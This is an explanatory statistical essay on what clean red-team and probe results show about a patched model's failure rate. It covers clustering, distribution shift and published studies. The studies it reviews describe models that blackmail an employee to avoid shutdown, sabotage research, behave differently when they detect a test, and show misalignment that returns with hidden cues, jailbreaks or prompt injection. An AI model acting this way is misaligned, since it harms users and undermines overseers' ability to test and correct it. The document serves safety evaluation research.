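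One trial can still be strong evidence if the campaign would usually break a bad model and rarely break a good one. Kaur illustrates this with invented success rates. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a good model:

| Success against a bad model | Success against a good model | Campaigns without a failure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
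| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

If a bad model fails 0.1% of fixed prompts and a good one fails 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts to match the evidence from the single campaign in the first row. A tester's high success rate alone is not a reason to trust their clean result. If a campaign breaks every model 90% of the time, whether good or bad, then its failure to break this one doesn't help tell which kind it is.

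Both success rates are hard to measure. If the developer runs ten campaigns against a model known to be bad and nine succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 55% to almost 100%. At 55%, the likelihood ratio in the first row falls from 9 to 2. The success rate against good models matters as much, and it may not be low. A model that fails only 0.1% of ordinary probes has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of 100 such probes, even if the tester uses no skill.

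A useful control is a bad model whose fault appears only in a rare situation, because the developer needs to know whether testers can find such faults. For example, the developer could train a copy of the patched model to give way only to users who claim to be doctors, then ask testers who don't know about the fault to look for it. The unpatched model is a poor control because it gives way so often that almost any tester would break it. Kaur points out that even with a better control, if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers' success rate could be higher on the control than on the real target.

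## How much evidence is lost when probes resemble one another?

Probes that share a template are not fully independent, just like the linked attempts in an adaptive campaign. The hypothetical developer's 20 families of 50 probes are therefore weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated conversations.

### Why similar probes pass or fail together

In the family where a user claims to be a historian and gives a wrong date, the developer writes one template and fills it with 50 events. Whether the model accepts the wrong date probably depends more on how it treats the claim of expertise, which is the same in every probe, than on which event it is. If the model rejects the first ten wrong dates, it will probably reject the other 40. If it didn't learn from the patch to resist a supposed expert, it may fail many of the 50.

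The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the correlation between the results of two probes from the same family. It is 0 when one result gives no information about the other, and 1 when all the probes in a family pass or all of them fail. Once one probe has failed, the chance that another from its family fails is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If p is 1%, even a ρ of 0.1 raises that chance to 10.9%, about eleven times the overall rate.

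### The design effect

Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several people in each household or village. Their usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which the resemblance increases the variance of an average. For families of m probes:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In a family of m probes, each probe has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds ρ to the design effect. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent probes that would measure the average equally well. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks also consist of prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

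The invented families are twice that size. With ρ = 0.1, their design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 probes provide about as much evidence as 169 independent ones. Putting 169 into the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to about 1.8%.

That last step is only an approximation. The design effect describes how much an average varies, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between sets of families with the same ρ. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and advises against calculating an exact interval from an effective sample size, which is usually not a whole number.

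### The beta-binomial model

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model instead. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Within a family, the probes are independent and fail at that family's rate. If the average failure rate is p, the chance that a family of m probes has no failures is:

product over j from 0 to m − 1 of (b + j) / (a + b + j)

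where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Raising this to the power of 20 gives the chance that all 20 families are clean. With ρ = 0.1, that chance falls to 5% when p is 0.86%, which is therefore the upper bound. It is nearly three times the bound for independent probes, but only half the bound from the effective sample size.

The 0.86% bound depends on the shape of the curve as well as on ρ. If a few families instead fail about 11% of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is still 0.1, but the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The beta distribution spreads the same number of failures over more families, so a sample of 20 is more likely to include one that fails.

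In the extreme case, each family is either wholly fixed or wholly unfixed. The developer then has only 20 observations, one per family, and up to 13.9% of families could be unfixed. If the model fails every probe in an unfixed family, its overall failure rate could also be 13.9%. If unfixed families still fail at the old 8%, the overall rate could be about 1.1%. (Fifty probes are enough to expose such a family about 98% of the time.)

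The same 1,000 clean probes can therefore support very different conclusions:

| Assumption | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent probes | 0.30% | 1 in 23,000 |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 0.86% | 3% |
| ρ = 0.1, effective sample size of 169 | 1.8% | 18% |
| All probes in a family pass or all fail | 13.9% | 82% |

### Where to get a value for ρ

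A run without failures gives no information about ρ, because every family has the same result. The developer can roughly estimate ρ from the unpatched model's 80 failures. If the failures were independent, each family would have only a 1.5% chance of containing none, so all 20 families would probably contain at least one. At ρ = 0.1, about five of the 20 would contain none.

That would also weaken the evidence for the repair, because only the other 15 families could show whether the patch had fixed anything. If each of those families counts as one observation, up to 18% of the kinds of situation that used to cause trouble could still be unrepaired.

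The patched model's ρ may well be higher than the unpatched model's. A patch that works completely on some families and not at all on others would increase the differences between them.

### More probes or more families?

Adding probes to the same families soon stops helping. With 20 families and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 200 (the number of families divided by ρ), however many probes the developer writes. The table shows the bounds for several clean tests with the same ρ:

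| Families | Probes in each | Total probes | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 1.8% | 0.86% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 1.5% | 0.41% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 | 0.42% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 0.18% | 0.09% |

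Under the beta-binomial model, writing ten times as many probes for the same 20 families roughly halves the bound, while testing ten times as many families cuts it to a tenth. A test of 1,000 probes in 200 families gives a slightly lower bound than one of 10,000 probes in 20 families. If the patch fixes each family either completely or not at all, extra probes in a family add almost no evidence.

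New families take more work than new probes, since a program can fill a template with 500 dates in a second but someone has to think of the template. Developers may be tempted to create families by splitting old ones, for example by counting historians and retired historians separately. The 200 families in the table count as 200 only if they are separate draws from the situations that the developer cares about. If one person or one model wrote all of them in an afternoon, they may share that writer's habits, and the families themselves would then be correlated. (Kinds of situation that no family covers are the subject of the next section.)

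Repeated grading has the same limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each answer ten times. The correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts provided only as much evidence as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same grader again is therefore a poor way to find failures it missed the first time.

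### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have also faced this problem. In 1964 Edmund Coleman complained that many studies of language drew general conclusions from the particular words they used. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells an illustration from Clark. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are real, but only for the words tested. The first experimenter happened to pick easy nouns, and every additional participant will find them easy too, so testing more people makes the false conclusion that nouns are easier to spell look more certain.

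*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) found in simulations that the usual tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The mistake has persisted. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have allowed for variation between the pictures or words they showed. They knew of no such study that had fully done so. When they reanalysed several datasets with that variation included, they found that the standard method had inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%.

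Their simulations show the same pattern as the table of families. The inflation grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. The standard analysis is correct if every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli. For a patch, the equivalent is a test with one probe per family.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in a 20-word list of "mango" and "peach", using 500 different lists. It was right 48.2% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, it was right 76.2% of the time. With the original wording but "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the two words, it was right 29.6% of the time. The usual margin of error for 500 trials, about four percentage points, is accurate for one wording and one pair of words but far too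 small for a claim about how well GPT-4 counts.

### Error bars for language models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies clustered standard errors, a standard method in the social sciences, to language-model testing. A standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample to another. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, so the standard error grows if the model tends to do better than average on both questions or worse on both.

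Miller compared the two versions on three public tests, using Anthropic's models. In two of them, each group is a set of questions about one passage of text. In the third, MGSM, it is one mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns below are rough values that follow from Miller's figures:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustering multiplies the standard error by | ρ | Effective sample size |
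|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,900 |

The ρ of 0.1 in the invented example is modest by this standard. But these figures are for ordinary right and wrong answers, and rare failures after a patch may cluster differently.

Other researchers have since used or extended the method. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that includes clustered standard errors, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach from two models to any number. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, generated 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates and clustered its standard errors by template.

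However, clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups (the invented developer has 20 families), a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

Clustered standard errors also fail completely when every probe passes. No result then differs from the average, so the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize the use of Miller's approach on small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual error bars when samples are large. They simulated small tests with grouped questions and checked how often each method's intervals contained the true value. Only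 the intervals from a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model contained it as often as they should have.

Their version starts with a range of plausible values for the average success rate and for ρ, the strength of the clustering, then weights them by how well they fit the results. A developer can use it without knowing ρ, but after a clean run the answer will depend heavily on the range chosen at the start.

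### What exactly was counted?

A published failure rate can also be hard to interpret because readers don't know what the developer counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

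But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card doesn't report the share of responses that were bad, which matters more for deployment because users receive responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four failed prompts could have produced 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses in one of these cases. Kaur notes that this describes intra-cluster correlation in words.

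The invented developer's claim of "no failures in 1,000 tests" could be similarly ambiguous. It might mean 1,000 prompts answered once each or 200 prompts answered five times each. The second is weaker evidence about new prompts, because the five answers to each prompt form a small cluster inside that prompt's family. Miller calculates how much repetition helps when the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

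Repeated answers to the same prompt help measure the probability that it elicits the behaviour. Longjohn and colleagues estimate these probabilities for a fixed set of prompts and can show, for instance, how many prompts fail more often than a given limit. Their uncertainty estimates don't cover how the model would handle other prompts.

Kaur suggests that developers publish the exact numbers of failures and trials, the unit they counted, the number of responses per prompt and an estimate of ρ. Readers could then calculate the bound under whichever assumption they find reasonable.

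### The training run as a cluster

For a claim about the recipe, the training run is the outermost cluster, and the hypothetical developer has tested only one. If each run either produces a sound patch or doesn't, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Three successes lower that limit to 63%, and five lower it to 45%. Lowering it below 10% takes 29 successes.

Safety can vary between training runs even when the training examples have nothing to do with safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions and measured how often the models then complied with 440 unsafe requests. They trained five versions of each model with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82%, although part of the spread came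 from randomness in the replies.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removed that second source of variation by always using the model's most probable next word. When the researchers retrained one recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice what the usual error bar allowed for. Until then, they had compared recipes assuming that a repeat would give the same score. Few researchers check this, because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. A patch with 500 examples is cheaper to repeat than most training, so the invented developer could reasonably train ten versions.

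Even ten versions would share the same starting model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 150 small models to separate the variation due to safety training from the variation due to the original, much longer training. When they repeated only the safety training, with the examples in a different order, the new model gave way to almost exactly the same jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), with a correlation of 0.98. When they also repeated the original training on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.81. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in 67% of comparisons when only the safety training was repeated, and in 27% when both stages were.

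If larger models behave similarly, ten versions of the invented patch would probably share many weak points, and testing all ten would give little evidence about how the 500 examples would work on next year's model. The families that caused the most trouble this year might not cause the most next year, so the developer would need to test the new model on a wide range of families again.

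## What do the probes say about situations they do not cover?

Even for this year's model, the 0.30% bound applies only to false corrections like those in the test. Let Q be the distribution that the probes come from, and P the distribution of real requests. Passing every probe drawn from Q does not limit the failure rate under P unless the developer knows or assumes something about how the two distributions are related.

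### A clean test of a bad model

Suppose every probe in the invented test is a typed message, and the patched model accepts a false correction whenever it is in an attached document. The model passes all 1,000 probes, but its failure rate in use equals the share of real false corrections that come in documents, which could be 1% or 90%. The model would pass a million typed probes in either case, so adding more of them can't show which rate is right. Kaur calls the missing piece a "linking assumption".

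Covariate shift is a change in how common each input is, while any given input still leads to the same outputs with the same probabilities. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies this case. A patched model's weights are fixed, so a given input has the same output probabilities in the test and in real use, as long as "input" includes everything that affects the reply, such as the system prompt, attached files and the randomness setting. The remaining question is how the mix of inputs differs between the test and real use.

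### A cap on the difference

If the developer knows that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, then each failing input adds at most ten times as much to the failure rate in use as in the test. The bound of 0.30% therefore becomes 3.0%. Bringing it back to 0.30% would take about 10,000 probes without a failure.

For example, documents might account for 30% of real false corrections but only 30 of the 1,000 probes, or 3%. In the worst case, all the remaining failures involve documents. Thirty probes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on documents, so the patch could fail on up to 2.9% of all false corrections (30% of 9.5%), close to the 3.0% from the cap. If 300 of the 1,000 probes had used documents, the overall bound would have stayed at 0.30%.

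The cap is hard to establish because it has to hold for every kind of request, including those nobody has thought of. If a request occurs in use but could never occur in the test, no cap exists. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* points out that much existing work assumes the ratio is capped or known exactly. Reweighting the results can correct a deliberately skewed sample, but it doesn't help here because, with no failures to weight, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

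### A distance between the test and real use

The developer could instead assume that Q and P are close overall. The simplest measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the test by at most this distance. If the distance is 5%, the bound rises from 0.30% to 5.3%, and extra probes cannot bring the bound below 5%.

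*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) gives guarantees that don't require access to the model's inner workings. They are based on another measure, the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For a pass-or-fail test, a bound of 0.30% rises to about 3.8% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and to about 22% at 0.3.

Estimating these distances for text is very hard because two samples of conversations rarely share even one input. Researchers therefore often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are near each other. They can then calculate the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance they would have to move the points in one sample to turn it into the other.

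This distance alone does not limit the failure rate. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound from it only by adding a proven limit on how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. We can't assume a language model has such a limit, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could make a harmful answer over a million times more likely.

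Even a distance of zero may not be enough if the right answer changes. Suppose a user says that a country has a new prime minister. The model should hold its position in a test written before the election, but accept the correction after it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that the usual bounds account for this problem with a term that is large when no single rule works well in both settings.

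### A weighted sum of groups

A developer who can sort requests into groups, or strata, can test each group separately and combine the results:

failure rate in use = sum over groups of (share of use × failure rate in the group)

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of this. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, which does not account for how often users make each kind of request. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and takes the share of each category from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

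On one benchmark, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But self-harm accounts for only 0.05% of WildChat queries, while sexual content accounts for 5.93%. Multiplying the two figures for each category gives about one unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

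This method needs reliable shares, and the probes in each group must resemble the real requests in that group. The Haiku figures probably fail the second condition, because people write benchmark requests to be harmful, while many real queries in the same category are harmless. A group without probes has no measured failure rate.

### When the families cover only part of use

Suppose the 20 families cover 90% of real false corrections, and the probes represent that part well. The developer can apply the 0.30% bound to the covered part, but has to assume a failure rate for the other 10%. If the model could fail every time there, the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.30% + 10%, or about 10%. If its failure rate there is no higher than the 8% measured before the patch, the overall bound is about 1.1%.

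| Share of use covered | Bound if the rest could always fail | Bound if the rest fails at most 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 0.38% |
| 99.9% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

Adding probes to the same families barely lowers the two bounds. With 90% coverage, 10,000 clean probes would lower them only to 10.0% and 0.83%. Correlation within families would raise all these figures. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) also gives the uncovered share its own term in a bound, and its method relies on that share being small.

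The 8% in the last column is uncertain. The unpatched model failed 8% of the probes and also fails 8% of the time in real use, so its failure rate in situations the probes don't cover should be about 8% too. But 80 failures in 1,000 probes is also compatible with a rate of 6.4% in the situations they do cover. The unpatched model's rate in the uncovered situations would then be about 22%, and the overall bound would be 2.5%. The patch could also have made the model worse in situations that nobody tested.

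### Estimating the share of use that nobody has seen

If the families already exist, the developer can measure their coverage by taking 1,000 real false corrections and counting how many fit a family. If 900 do, coverage is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 88% to 92%.

It is harder to measure coverage if the developer reads those 1,000 conversations first and writes a family for every kind that appears in them. All 1,000 will then fit, but new conversations may not. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this problem:

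share of use belonging to unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of conversations)

If 100 kinds of conversation appear exactly once in the sample of 1,000, about 10% of real use belongs to kinds that the sample does not contain. Each of those 100 conversations is the only one of its kind, so a conversation chosen at random from the sample has a 10% chance of being a kind that does not appear among the other 999. The next real conversation has almost the same chance of being a kind that does not appear in the sample.

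Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, according to his colleague I. J. Good, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. If a program has run without an error so far, its first error will be something new, so the chance of an error on the next input can't exceed the chance of seeing anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this limit as a measure of the risk that remains after testing. For the patch, the limit is about 10%, close to the first bound for 90% coverage.

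The estimate is fairly accurate when the unseen share is large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for large samples. With 1,000 conversations, the typical error is no more than about 2.5 percentage points, which is acceptable for an estimate of 10% but too imprecise to tell 0.1% from 1%. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, although unseen kinds could easily make up one request in 1,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share accurately in relative terms without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows why even a small unseen share can matter, as described below.

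The result also depends on what counts as a kind. The unseen share is 100% if every conversation is its own kind and zero if "false correction" is a single kind. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to distances, so the developer can count how many conversations have no close neighbour in the sample instead of sorting them into kinds. Someone still has to decide what distance counts as close. For a patch, two conversations should count as the same kind only if the model is likely to respond to them in the same way, which is hard to know before testing.

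### How close do tests come to real use?

Kaur used word counts and embeddings to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used safety benchmark, with 9,089 real user queries from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between prompts within each benchmark was 0.18 to 0.19, but their average similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06. The two benchmarks were also roughly as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both is not the same as passing a representative test.

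However, the real queries came from ordinary use. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and their designers never meant them to resemble ordinary traffic. They might still resemble deliberate attacks on a model, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues conducted five interviews with benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) and likewise found no clear view of how to make results carry over to deployed systems.

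A company with its own users can take probes from their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used a model grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

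When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time, and 92% of the time for disallowed content, such as sexual material. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, cover only disallowed content and were right 54% of the time. Probes chosen because they make the unpatched model fail are good for measuring the repair but may likewise be poor at predicting the failure rate in use. For GPT-5.4, the simulation itself beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories.

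The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The simulation predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, using older conversations would still have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. If the same factor applied to the invented patch, the bound would rise from 0.30% to 0.75%. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show what would happen after a sudden change, such as giving the model new abilities. Their sample also left out conversations with attached files, so it would have missed a patch that failed only on documents.

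Testing on real conversations also reduces the risk that a model recognises the test and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of samples from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

Outside researchers can use older public conversations, with less accurate results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. 95% of the predicted misbehaviour rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. WildChat contains little agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, so the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to such work.

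### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show how large the gap between tested and untested situations can be. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues tested three interventions against this:

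- mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones
- training on harmless examples afterwards
- inoculation prompting, or otherwise presenting the bad behaviour in training as something the user wants

The standard test has eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck and what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and had other models grade them. They repeated the test with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This request is harmless but resembles the insecure-code training examples.

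| Model and training | Bad answers, standard test | Bad answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

If one request in five resembled the coding prompt, the weighted overall rate for GPT-4o with the 90% mixture would be about 5%, over ten times the rate on the standard test. A developer who saw only the standard test would have concluded that mixing in harmless examples had almost solved the problem.

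The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data were recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish or seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the eight ordinary questions. If its answers are treated as 800 independent probes, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is 0.37%. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were bad.

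Training on harmless examples afterwards worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. With the coding prompt, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, which they describe as ten times the rate on the standard test. Across three trained models with 800 answers from each, that is roughly ten bad answers against one. (A figure caption gives 0.1% for the standard test, apparently for one of the three models.) In the model they examined closely, the bad answers came from only two of the eight questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

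Inoculation prompting gave the most extreme result. The training data included 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when they received a question in this format and no system prompt. Inoculation added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of the ten models trained this way, it largely removed the behaviour when the system prompt was absent, but those nine gave the name Hitler almost every time when it was present. Models trained without inoculation never gave that name under the same prompt.

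So on that input, the intervention raised the failure rate from zero to nearly 100%. The 1.1% bound for the invented patch assumes nothing like this has happened in the 10% of use that the families miss. The cue would also have been hard to guess, because even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behaviour back. With a different inoculation prompt, however, only close paraphrases brought it back.

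The interventions still reduced bad behaviour overall, often even when the cue was present, and Dubiński and colleagues think they may be worth using. They describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they did not test full reinforcement learning. Inoculation caused less trouble when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a model safety training after it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Its bad behaviour disappeared in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic work.

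The invented developer could look for such cues by rerunning the same 1,000 probes inside a coding template, a long document and several system prompts. A program can do this with little effort, and any failures would show which new families of probes to write. The developer should also include the settings in which the model first learned to give way, if they are known. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that people who don't know which training data caused a behaviour will guess its cues, and they think searching every possible cue may be impractical.

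## How far have small fixes carried over in published experiments?

Nobody can search every possible cue, so a developer may want to know how other fixes have fared in situations that their training did not cover. Several groups, mostly at AI companies, have tested this. Not all of their fixes were narrow patches, since some used a few thousand examples and others took up 5% of a training run. Most of the researchers measured whether a model improved on unfamiliar tests. The hypothetical developer needs to know whether the model now fails less than 0.30% of the time, which is a more demanding standard.

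### Training on close copies of the test

Anthropic tests its models with fictional dilemmas in which a model works by itself with tools such as email and can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave this way. The researchers used three tests, which give the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

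The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the tests, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not misbehaved. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training situations closely resembled the tests.

Training on better responses helped much more. The researchers generated transcripts using added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, then deleted those instructions before training. The best version cut the rate to about 3%. Increasing the training set from about 30 million to 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) cut it to about 1%.

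A developer who saw only those three tests would probably have declared the problem solved. But training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Something similar happened in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.)

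Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The hypothetical developer would run the same risk if it drew its 500 training examples and 20 probe families from the same scenarios.

They still think it is sensible to train on exactly the inputs that cause trouble for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak, but they see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure. Giving way to false corrections could be either kind of problem. If the model hasn't learned how to handle one form of pushback, 500 examples of that form may be enough to fix it. If it gives way because it generally tends to please users, the same examples may only hide that tendency in the cases the developer tests.

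An experiment on jailbreaks shows that a fix aimed at one test may do little elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to fix small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received the model's benchmark scores and tried again. It never saw the test questions.

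Three teams of agents worked on jailbreaks in the same model, each guided by a different benchmark. Each agent's best method closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, with a median of 69% on one benchmark, 24% on another and 79% on the third. The researchers then ran each team's winning method on three benchmarks that had not guided it. For every team, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

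Even so, a fix guided by one benchmark sometimes carries over to another. Another team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Its winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark that guided the search. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, respectively. It closed 69% on a fourth benchmark, where the model uses tools to carry out tasks, although to a human reader that benchmark looks the least like the first. How different two benchmarks look is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a fix will carry over between them.

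### Training further from the test

Kutasov and colleagues got their best result by training on conversations in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model, which has no tools and can only talk, gives thoughtful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the three tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of close copies. It also did better on the audits than the models trained on close copies.

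They also trained on material even less like the test: documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AI systems behaving well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large effect for such material, but a model that blackmails in about a fifth of tests still has the problem. Anthropic also reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that teaching models the content of their spec, another written description of intended behaviour, improves how they generalize from later training.

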